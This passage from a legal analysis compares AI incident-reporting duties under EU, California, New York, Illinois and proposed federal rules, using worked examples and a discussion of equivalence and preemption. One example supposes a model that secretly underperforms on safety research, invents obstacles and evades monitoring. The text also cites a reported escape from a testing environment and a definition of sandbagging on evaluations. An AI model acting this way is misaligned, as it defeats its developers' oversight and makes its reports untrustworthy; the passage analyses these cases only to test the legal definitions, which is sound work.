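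The public will get only summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both must be anonymized and aggregated, which will be difficult if a handful of companies report only one or two incidents in a year.

### Results for four events

The following results apply to the developer described above, once all the rules are in force.

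| Event | Article 73 | Code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy model weights; nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A patient dies after a medical device misreads a scan | No report on the death; medical-device law covers it | 10 days | No report, unless there was loss of control | Same as California |
| A hiring tool rejects women on a large scale | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days | No report | No report |
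| A model misleads its developer; nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 15 days, if the deception meets every part of the definition | 72 hours, on the same condition |

None of the four events clearly requires a report in all three jurisdictions.

### Stolen model weights

The developer reports the theft to the AI Office within five days. The European Commission's code defines exfiltration to include unauthorized access to weights in secure storage, so a developer that finds an intruder on the server shouldn't wait a week to establish whether the files were taken.

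Reporting a theft within five days is the better choice and adds little burden, although a signatory could still argue that the code doesn't require it. The code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention theft. On that reading, the five-day deadline applies only to cybersecurity breaches that also cause one of the Act's harms. But a developer rarely knows within five days whether a theft will lead to harm, so this reading makes the deadline nearly useless. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

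In California and New York, staff record that nobody has died or suffered bodily injury, and they file no report. They can't close the case, because a later injury would make the theft reportable. The dates below follow one theft through 2027.

| Date | Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Security staff confirm that an intruder copied the weights | Start counting the EU's five days |
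| March 8 | The cause is still unclear | Send the first report to the AI Office by the end of the day |
| April 5 and May 3 | The investigation continues | Send the AI Office an update, at least every four weeks |
| May 10, 9 a.m. | Police tell the developer that extortionists used the stolen model to disable a clinic's equipment and seriously injured a patient | Start counting for New York and California, and for the new harm in the EU |
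| May 11, 9 a.m. | The extortionists are still threatening other clinics | Have warned a suitable authority by this time |
| May 13, 9 a.m. | 72 hours have passed | Have reported to New York |
| May 25 | 15 days have passed | Report to California by the end of the day, and the patient's injury to the AI Office |
| May 31 and June 28 | The investigation continues | Send the AI Office further updates |
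| July 1 | The developer finishes its corrective measures | Treat the incident as resolved |
| August 30 | 60 days have passed | Send the final report to the AI Office by the end of the day |

Although the thieves still have the weights on July 1, the code allows the developer to treat the incident as resolved. Its definition of a resolved incident requires only corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the remaining systemic risks.

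By May 10, the AI Office has known about the theft for two months, while emergency planners in California and New York may be hearing of it for the first time. If the intruder also took users' personal data in March, the developer would have had to consider a separate notice under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Changes to that law and to the EU's cybersecurity rules are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

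### A death linked to a medical system

Suppose the scan reader misses a bleed in a patient's brain, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies. Article 73 sets a ten-day deadline for reporting deaths, but a later paragraph limits reports on AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, to breaches of fundamental rights. The death instead falls under the reporting rules of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also set a ten-day limit for deaths.

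The limit in Article 73 doesn't affect the reporting duty for general-purpose models. Because the scan reader uses the developer's own general-purpose model, the code requires a report to the AI Office within ten days after the developer learns that the model was involved. Device regulators and the AI Office could therefore receive separate reports of the same death. The code already applies, but the high-risk rules for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

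Article 73 would apply if the investigation found a pattern of discrimination, such as the software missing bleeds far more often in patients from one ethnic group. The developer might then also owe a report on the discrimination to the national authority that the member state has chosen to receive such reports.

The reporting duty also depends on the product. Software that ranks emergency calls for ambulance dispatchers is high-risk under Annex III, and it usually isn't a medical device. If it ranks a heart attack last and the patient dies, the provider must file an ordinary Article 73 report within ten days.

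An incorrect scan result is hard to describe as loss of control under California or New York law, and no theft occurred. The developer would not file a report, but would record its reasons. It would have to reconsider if the product acted on its own. For example, if a model adjusting a patient's drug dose ignored repeated commands to stop and the patient died, the developer would have to report the event in New York within 72 hours and in California within 15 days.

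The faulty scan reader may still be running in forty other hospitals, but that doesn't trigger the states' 24-hour rule either, because the death wasn't a critical safety incident. Protection for patients there depends on medical-device law and on how quickly the company withdraws the product.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

Once the high-risk rules apply to hiring systems in December 2027, this event becomes the clearest case for an Article 73 report. The European Commission's draft uses almost exactly this example twice, describing a recruitment system that discards candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and an employer that looks only at the candidates who passed.

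The date on which the company became aware of the incident is hard to determine because there was no accident to witness. An analyst notices on January 10, 2028 that the tool rejects women at twice the rate of men with similar qualifications. The company's lawyers spend two weeks checking whether a lawful criterion explains the gap, and conclude on January 24 that none does. If the company became aware on January 10, its report is due by January 25, the day after the lawyers finish. If it became aware on January 24, the report is due by February 8. The later awareness date is easier to defend if the gap could plausibly have had an innocent explanation, but much harder if the company had ignored complaints since November.

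If the tool is used in several countries, the deadline may shrink to two days. The AI Act sets that limit for a "widespread infringement", which it defines in two ways. One is harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where, for example, the provider is based. The other is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time. A German company whose tool rejects women in Germany, France and Spain appears to meet both definitions.

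The company could argue that each rejected applicant has an individual interest, not a collective one. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, none of which closely resembles a job application. But the draft also describes a collective interest as one that a group of people share, and equal treatment of women surely fits. The company should plan for the two-day deadline. It can file an incomplete report first, and will almost certainly need to.

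The code separately requires a report within 15 days if the model's involvement led to the breach. Because the developer built the hiring tool on its own model, both reports go to the AI Office, possibly on two different forms. Combining them would be an obvious improvement. The developer does not have to report the event to California or New York under their frontier AI laws, because lost job opportunities are neither bodily injuries nor catastrophes of the kind those laws list.

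### A model that misleads its developer

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff have seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the company's monitoring has mostly missed this. Only the definition that California and New York share might cover the event.

Inventing an obstacle looks like a deceptive technique, and the target was the developer. The exception for testing probably wouldn't cover what staff saw in ordinary work, but it might cover later experiments the developer set up to measure the behavior. The event less clearly meets the other two parts of the definition.

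The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Poor research by itself isn't an attack on a control, and a monitor can miss behavior that the model made no effort to hide. The case for subversion would be stronger if the model had sabotaged a monitoring tool that the company then used.

The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would say that some unfinished coding tasks fall far short of that standard. A regulator could answer that safety research exists to prevent catastrophes, and that a model that quietly weakens it leaves the company less able to detect a dangerous successor. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer's fits the wording better because the statute limits catastrophic risk to very large disasters with a few listed causes.

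On these facts, the developer could defend a decision not to report, although a regulator might read the statute differently. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether the developer had reported, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The deadlines are also hard to apply to behavior that emerges gradually. A researcher might notice something odd in the first week, finish a controlled comparison in the fifth, and send it to the company's lawyers in the sixth. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident in the sixth week. In New York, the comparison might supply enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the 72 hours would start in the fifth week.

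In the EU, no report is due, because nobody suffered a listed harm. The European Commission's code defines deception to include a model performing badly on purpose when it detects an evaluation, or otherwise undermining oversight. But the code treats deception as a source of risk for developers to assess. At most, the episode might count as a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses appear in reports only as background to an actual serious incident.

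The AI Office could still learn of the behavior through the developer's Model Report, the document in which a signatory describes a model's risks and safeguards. If the developer updates that report, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

### One internal definition or separate tests

A developer could avoid much of this analysis by adopting one broad internal definition and sending every event that meets it to every authority. Staff would need less legal training, and the developer would not miss deadlines while its lawyers debated whether an event counted as "loss of control". Penalties also give large developers a reason to do this. In New York, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while the act sets no specific penalty for an unnecessary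 report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this civil penalty.

The broad definition works badly as a rule for filing, though. Reporting all four events through all four channels would produce 16 filings, while the AI laws and the code call for only four, or six if the model's deception qualifies in both states. According to the European Commission's draft, authorities would receive information that requires no action from them if reports weren't filtered by seriousness. Extra filings also create work for the company, because a high-risk incident report in the EU leads to an investigation and a risk assessment, and the code calls for a new report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved.

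The state forms cause a more basic problem because they include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The hiring tool event doesn't qualify, so a company could not answer truthfully. It could write that it was reporting as a precaution, but the report might then lose confidentiality. In the version of SB 53 at AGORA, the public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted under the reporting section, and New York's wording is almost the same. A journalist could argue that a report about another kind of event falls outside the exemption. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might still protect parts of the report.

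Separate filings about the same event can appear to contradict each other. A developer might tell the AI Office that its model contributed to a death and tell California nothing, or give New York an earlier date of discovery than it gives California. These differences can be correct because the legal tests differ, but they will look bad if officials compare the filings. California and New York both prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The simplest protection is to write a single chronology, base every report on it, and keep each legal conclusion in a separate document.

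Companies shouldn't need to avoid filing for fear of making an admission, because New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm.

The best arrangement is therefore a broad definition for internal reports and separate tests for reports to governments. Employees would report any injury, unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, deception or sign of discrimination, without deciding whether a law covers it. A small legal and technical team would then apply each law's test and record the result. This costs more than a single rule, and a start-up with twenty staff may struggle to run it, but most companies subject to all these laws are large enough to manage.

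### Developers' published procedures

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer *handles* them. Neither statute expressly requires a framework to set internal deadlines or name the person who decides whether to report.

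Frameworks from 2025, before the state laws took effect, discussed reporting in general terms. xAI's framework stated that the company would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework stated that the company aimed to share information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both commitments cover danger that hasn't yet caused harm, which the state definitions mostly leave out.

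The European Commission's code gives more attention to who is responsible. Signatories make senior managers responsible for responding to serious incidents, and the code suggests the head of research or the head of product. Either may have strong reasons not to report a problem with a new release. The code partly addresses this by requiring a separate executive, who is not responsible for the core business activities that may create the risk, to support and monitor risk management. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never see how a company divides these roles.

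A published procedure can impose stricter duties on a company than the statute does. New York's penalties also apply to a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. A company that promises in its framework to report every theft of model weights within 48 hours would have to do so, even though the act requires a report only if someone is hurt. Lawyers will therefore be tempted to keep the published version vague.

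## When federal reporting counts as state compliance

Once a suitable federal standard exists, equivalence clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws could let a developer file one federal report instead of reporting the same incident to all three states. The wording of each clause determines how far the federal standard can fall short of the state's rules and still count, and whether state officials would see the report.

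### How California's clause works

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The end of that section, in the text at Counsel Stack, lets federal reporting take their place in five steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A frontier developer declares to the office that it intends to comply by following that document.
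3. California then treats the developer as complying with the section, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke it if the federal document no longer qualifies.

The office may designate a document but doesn't have to. Any document it designates must have requirements for critical safety incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general consumer-protection rule that also covered AI accidents would fail the second condition, however strict it was.

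The federal document doesn't have to be binding. A federal agency could publish voluntary advice on reporting AI incidents, and California could designate it. California law would then require a developer that opted in to follow the advice, even though the developer could ignore it everywhere else.

Opting in can also leave a developer worse off. If the designated federal rule requires a report within 72 hours and the developer reports on day five, it has broken California law, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. A developer therefore has little reason to opt in unless the federal rule binds it anyway or is easier to comply with in some other respect.

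The phrase "to the extent that" is the hardest to interpret. If a federal rule omits an event California covers, a developer that has met every federal requirement could argue that California must treat it as complying with the whole section, so it owes nobody a report on that event. The state could reply that federal compliance counts only for the events the federal rule covers. The text slightly favors the developer, because the extent depends on how well the developer meets the federal standard, and it can fully meet that standard without reporting the omitted event. On that reading, the office has to find any gaps before it designates the document.

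### The clauses in New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats most of California's clause but adds a duty that California's lacks. A developer that relies on federal reporting must send the state's new office a copy of each incident report that the federal standard requires, at the same time as it sends the report to the federal authorities. The New York State Senate text places this duty on the developer, so the office doesn't depend on the federal agency to share reports.

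In New York, federal reporting replaces only the duty to report incidents. Large developers must still give the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. California is similar, because the duty to submit those summaries is in a different section of the code.

Illinois takes a broader approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, puts the clause under the heading "Interoperability". The clause requires the state's emergency management agency to designate qualifying federal documents, which it can do on its website without adopting a regulation. A developer that opts in counts as complying with the whole act, including the parts on safety frameworks and audits.

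In exchange, a federal document must meet stricter conditions to qualify. It must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted law kept the audit condition.

| | California | New York | Illinois (May 2026 amendment) |
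|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have to designate a qualifying document? | No | No | Yes |
| How it designates one | By regulation | By regulation | On its website |
| Must the federal document require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| What federal compliance replaces | The incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |
| Must the developer send the state a copy? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
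| If the document no longer qualifies | The office must revoke the regulation | The office must revoke the regulation | The agency must update its website |

The last row shows a gap in the Illinois amendment. California and New York both end a developer's protection when the state revokes its regulation. The Illinois amendment mentions only the developer's own withdrawal, so a developer could argue that its old declaration still protects it after the agency has removed the federal document from the list. A court would probably reject that argument because the clause depends on a designated document, but legislators could have settled the point by adding a few words.

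A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would require a safety protocol. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a substantially similar protocol could comply by signing an agreement with a federal agency or by accepting certain EU requirements. An individual agreement is a weaker basis for equivalence than a published rule, because two companies could negotiate different terms that the public might not see.

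### Whether any federal document qualifies

The clauses appear to be unused as of December 2026. Those in New York and Illinois don't take effect until January 2027, and Congress hasn't passed an AI incident-reporting law that California could designate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, called federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term.

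Existing federal programs serve other purposes. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a White House executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. Such testing isn't incident reporting, so California could designate a document from that program only if it also set standards for reporting incidents. Federal cybersecurity rules do require some incident reports, but their purpose is to protect networks and data, so they are unlikely to meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

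Federal guidance would be the quickest route to a designation because it wouldn't require Congress to act. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers on testing and standards, could publish a reporting standard. If that standard matched California's definition and deadlines, the state's emergency office could designate it.

The most developed candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It uses the term "critical safety incident" and the same computing threshold as the states, but defines the term more broadly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt. Developers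 would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The deadline would be 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute.

The bill would therefore require the stolen weights in the earlier example to be reported within three days, while California and New York would not require a report until an injury occurred. It also widens the definition of catastrophic risk to include a model's help in developing a cyber weapon. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to build such a weapon and caused $3 billion in damage, the bill could require a federal report, even if people directed every step.

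An event in July 2026 shows the difference. An AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems, as Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, noted when the bill was introduced. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill's wording on loss of control as covering any escape of this kind. That reading is plausible, though its author also wants the sponsors to define the term clearly enough to prevent disputes. In California, an escape that injured nobody would qualify only if it met the narrow test for deceiving the developer.

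The bill's definition and ordinary deadline look stricter than those in any of the three state laws, but two smaller differences could still hold up a designation. The more important is that the sponsors' summary mentions nothing like the states' 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. Without such a rule, a developer that relied on federal reporting could wait three days before warning anyone about a continuing danger. The bill also requires less information. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved, but no description of what happened. The Under Secretary could require a description by regulation, and few officials would reject a federal standard over that omission.

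Illinois would also have to examine the audit requirements. The federal bill requires an annual audit only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in such spending would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The agency would have to decide whether a gap affecting perhaps one or two companies matters.

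### A shorter deadline with a narrower definition

A federal rule that is stricter than California's in one respect and weaker in another would be a harder case. For example, a federal agency might require frontier developers to report within 48 hours, but only when an incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures someone. The table compares this hypothetical rule with California's ordinary deadline.

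| Event | California | Imaginary federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves use stolen weights to attack a clinic, and a patient dies | 15 days | 48 hours |
| A developer loses control of a model running a warehouse robot, which breaks a worker's finger | 15 days | No report |
| A model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage but injures nobody | 15 days | No report |
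| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days | No report |

A developer asking for a designation would stress the word "substantially", which allows for some differences. It could also point out that the condition applies to the federal reporting requirements and doesn't expressly require every element to match. Emergency officials might prefer learning of a death within two days to learning of a broken finger within 15 days.

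A shorter deadline doesn't make up for the missing events, because it only speeds up reports that the federal rule already requires. Those events include deception that harms nobody and a $2 billion attack, which is one of the catastrophes that SB 53 exists to address. The statute's equivalence test covers requirements for "critical safety incident reporting", a term California defines by listing four kinds of event. A rule that omits one kind entirely, and large parts of the others, isn't substantially equivalent to one that covers all four.

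The result might change if the federal rule left out only minor injuries. It would then cover everything on California's list except the broken finger, and would require reports in less than a seventh of the time California allows. The word "substantially" could reasonably be read to allow that omission.

A partial designation would be a sensible compromise. The Office of Emergency Services could accept the 48-hour rule for deaths and serious injuries, and state in its regulation that developers must report every other critical safety incident directly to California. The clause doesn't expressly allow this. The office could cite the words "to the extent that" for some support, but a developer could object that a document either meets the conditions or doesn't.

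The office would also have to check when the federal deadline starts. If the 48 hours began only when the developer confirmed the cause, and confirming it took three weeks, the federal report would be due eight days after California's.

Each state compares the federal rule with its own law, so the same rule can count as equivalent in California but not in New York. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act gave developers 15 days to report, the same as California, while New York and Illinois allow three. California could have accepted that deadline as equivalent, but New York could hardly have done so. If California had accepted it, a developer could have reported to the federal government instead of California but would still have had to file with New York and Illinois.

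### How preemption differs

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Lawyers call this preemption. States can similarly preempt local rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the laws of California and Illinois both stop local governments from regulating in this area.

Under an equivalence clause, the state judges whether the federal standard is good enough, and the developer chooses whether to use it. The state duty still applies to any developer that doesn't opt in. Preemption removes that duty for everyone, even if the state considers the federal replacement inadequate, and Congress can preempt state law without replacing it.

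In 2025, Congress came close to passing a moratorium that, as Bullock describes it, would have displaced state laws aimed specifically at AI and put essentially nothing in their place. The Senate defeated the attempt to restrict state regulation that July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

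The equivalence clause and federal preemption could conflict over the standard that the order asked the commission to consider. If the commission adopted a standard that covered critical safety incidents, California could designate it under the equivalence clause. Even if California didn't, the commission could argue that the standard preempted the state's reporting duty. Developers would report to a federal body under either mechanism if the standard were strong. California could refuse to designate a weak standard, but it would still have to obey preemption unless a court found that the commission had exceeded its powers. The commission's authority over AI models is open to serious doubt.

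### The federal bills of 2026

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It included an incident-reporting duty similar to those in California and New York, but its preemption covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," not only incident-reporting laws.

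Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Courts have no precedent for the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expected them to apply it to more than the three frontier laws. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting only if it sets strong federal rules on the same subjects.

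The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. "New" could be read to spare laws already in force, but the office's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

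If Congress passed the bill in this form, the state equivalence clauses would have almost no effect on incident reporting. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports, and those who did could enforce the federal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's reports would go to its attorney general instead of its emergency planners, so the attorney general would need a way to pass urgent ones to the planners.

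*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a court could strike down the bill's transparency rules, including the federal reporting duty, and leave the ban on state rules standing permanently. This is the most serious risk. The bill has no severability clause, which would state what happens to the rest of a law when a court strikes down part of it, so the outcome would depend on the court. It might instead decide that Congress wouldn't have wanted the ban without the rules. Under an equivalence clause, California's duty would survive the same ruling. The emergency office would have to revoke its designation of the federal rule, which would no longer qualify, and developers would go back to reporting to the state.

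Preemption would also make the definition harder to update. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that active legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. The group wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but the summary lists no power to change the definition of an incident.

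An equivalence clause lets a state keep raising its own standard. If California began to require reports of stolen weights even when nobody was hurt, a federal document that did not cover such thefts might stop being equivalent, in which case the office would have to revoke the document's designation. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but the state could respond to a new kind of incident without permission from Congress.

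The bill's sponsors want preemption to create one set of rules. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters cites the need to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". That description doesn't fit incident reporting very well at present, because the three states use almost identical definitions and their equivalence clauses already offer a way to accept one federal report. The case for preemption becomes stronger as more states legislate. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with the existing state laws. Each additional state with an equivalence clause would add another agency that must decide for itself about the federal rule.

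Neither chamber of Congress has settled the matter. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of September. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had one Republican sponsor when it went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

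### What equivalence clauses would save

Equivalence clauses would spare developers some duplicate reporting. After a serious loss of control, a developer with customers nationwide will owe reports to four state bodies while it is still trying to contain the problem, and a federal duty would add a fifth recipient. If all three states designated the federal standard, the developer could file one federal report and send New York a copy.

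Counting a federal report as state compliance saves developers less work than it appears to, because the state forms are so short. Most of the work is in deciding whether an event qualifies under a second legal definition, and a developer has already done that if the federal and state definitions are the same. Opting in saves more work when the definitions differ, but the federal standard is then less likely to be equivalent.

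These clauses may be more valuable for getting reports to people who can use them. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more regulatory expertise and resources than any state and is the only body that can realistically manage complex national security risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53's reporting section gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

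Those advantages would matter only if federal officials used them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no money and no power to demand documents, and it doesn't require anyone to escalate an ordinary incident report to the Secretary. A report could therefore reach an official who can't demand the model's logs. California's reporting section doesn't expressly give its office that power either, so a designation might not make this worse, but it wouldn't necessarily deliver the expertise that supporters expect.

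The clauses also suit companies that want state laws to lead to a national standard. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states establish a common framework and federal policy converges with it. An equivalence clause lets that happen without states first giving up their laws. It also gives federal drafters a reason to match or exceed the state definition, since a weaker federal rule wouldn't qualify as equivalent.

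### What the states could lose

California might never receive a report, because its clause expressly allows a federal standard that doesn't require reporting to the state and doesn't require the developer to send the state a copy. State emergency planners could learn of a dangerous incident from the news, or from federal officials if they chose to share it.

This would also weaken California's public reporting. According to the State of California, the annual summary covers incidents the emergency office has reviewed. If three of four developers switched to federal reporting, the summary could show a sharp fall in incidents even though nothing had become safer. To avoid misleading readers, the summary would at least need to state how many developers had opted in to federal reporting.

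Enforcement would be harder too. A developer that fails to meet the designated federal standard violates California law, but the attorney general can't act on a late or missing report without knowing about the incident. The attorney general would also have to prove a breach of the federal standard, possibly after the responsible federal agency had decided that the developer did nothing wrong.

Supporters of California's approach can reply that the federal and California governments already share information on many emergencies, and that a federal agency could agree to forward AI incident reports. That would help, but a new administration could end the agreement. New York's copy requirement is more reliable and takes developers almost no extra effort. However, it covers only reports that the federal standard requires, so New York receives no copy of a report on an event the standard omits.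 A federal rule that classified some reports as secret could also conflict with the copy requirement, and New York's clause doesn't address this.

The federal government can also withdraw guidance abruptly. In 2022 it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, by executive order rather than by statute. A departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025 while it was still investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of telecommunications networks, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. A voluntary reporting standard for AI incidents would be just as easy to withdraw.

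California's clause addresses this by requiring the office to revoke a designation that no longer qualifies, but the revocation may come late. Suppose a federal agency withdraws its guidance and closes its reporting inbox on March 1, a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured on April 10, and California revokes its regulation on June 1. Under the statute, the developer's protection lasts until the revocation, so in April the developer could argue that it was still following the designated guidance and had nowhere to send a report. California could answer that a developer can't meet a reporting standard if no one receives its report. The developer's safe choice is to withdraw its declaration on March 1 and report the April incident to California.

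The emergency office could close most of this gap when it writes the designation. Its regulation could end the designation automatically if the federal agency withdraws the document, weakens it or stops accepting reports. The office could also designate a specific dated version of the document, so that later changes wouldn't count until the office had reviewed them.

Requiring copies is harder for the office to do alone. A developer could object that the legislature specifically allowed federal standards that send no reports to California, and that the office can't add a duty the statute leaves out. The legislature could settle the question by copying New York's sentence into SB 53, preferably before the office designates anything.

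## When reports under other or foreign laws are recognised

The equivalence clauses in California, New York and Illinois cover only federal standards. None of the AI laws in these states or the EU accepts a report to a foreign authority in place of its own. A developer that has reported a fatal loss of control to the EU's AI Office must still report it to all three states, and its state reports don't meet the EU's requirement.

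Article 73 of the AI Act has an exception for other reporting laws, but paragraph 9, as published on activemind.legal, limits it to "Union legislative instruments", meaning EU laws. Article 55, which sets the duty for model developers, has no such exception. The Illinois bill SB 3444 comes closest to recognising foreign reports. It would let a developer rely on certain EU requirements for safety protocols, but not for incident reports.

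Regulators have more experience recognizing each other's reports within one country or the EU. A law can accept a report that a company files under another law, or drop part of its own reporting duty where another law applies. Several laws can also keep their separate duties but share one filing channel.

### How the AI Act narrows its own duty

Paragraph 9 applies to high-risk systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure. If another EU law with "equivalent" reporting obligations binds the provider, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, not deaths, injuries, infrastructure disruption or damage to property or the environment. Paragraph 10 does the same for medical devices, but it names the device regulations, so nobody has to work out whether they are equivalent.

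EU legislators removed most of the listed harms from the reporting duty of a whole class of providers, rather than counting a report under another law as a report under Article 73. A provider in that class doesn't have to opt in, send a copy or show that it reported anywhere else. If it hides a death that the other law required it to report, it breaks that law but not Article 73. Under California's clause, by contrast, a developer that fails to meet the designated federal standard also violates California law.

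Keeping the fundamental-rights part makes sense. Laws on the security of banks and power grids are meant to collect reports of outages and attacks, so a discriminatory credit score would probably never appear in those reports.

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance on Article 73 recognises reports made under DORA, which covers the computer systems of financial firms; NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, which cover essential services; and the medical device rules. The law firm welcomes the arrangement for preventing duplicate reports and giving companies legal certainty. It does prevent duplicates, but the legal certainty is more doubtful, because another law can require incident reports without covering the same incidents as Article 73.

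Suppose an electricity company develops its own AI system to control its grid. The system switches on a line while a technician is repairing it, and the technician dies. Nobody attacked the computers and no customer lost power. NIS2 requires a report when an incident significantly affects the company's services, so it may not require one here. If NIS2 counts as equivalent, Article 73 doesn't require a report either. Workplace-safety rules probably would require one, but a labor inspector may have no reason to tell the AI regulator that software switched on the line.

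A regulator could try to close this gap by treating a law as "equivalent" only if it covers the same harms as the AI Act. However, equivalence under paragraph 9 depends on the law, not the individual incident, so if NIS2 did not qualify, the electricity company would have to report every serious outage twice. The legislators could have avoided both problems by exempting only incidents that the provider has to report under the other law.

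The exemption also depends on who built the system. If the electricity company buys it from a software firm that NIS2 doesn't cover, paragraph 9 doesn't apply to the firm, which keeps the full Article 73 duty. After a serious and irreversible outage, the electricity company could then have to report under NIS2 and its supplier under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the exemption as one for *sectors* with equivalent obligations, which would cover both companies. But the Act refers to providers, so a supplier would be unwise to rely on the looser description.

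### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

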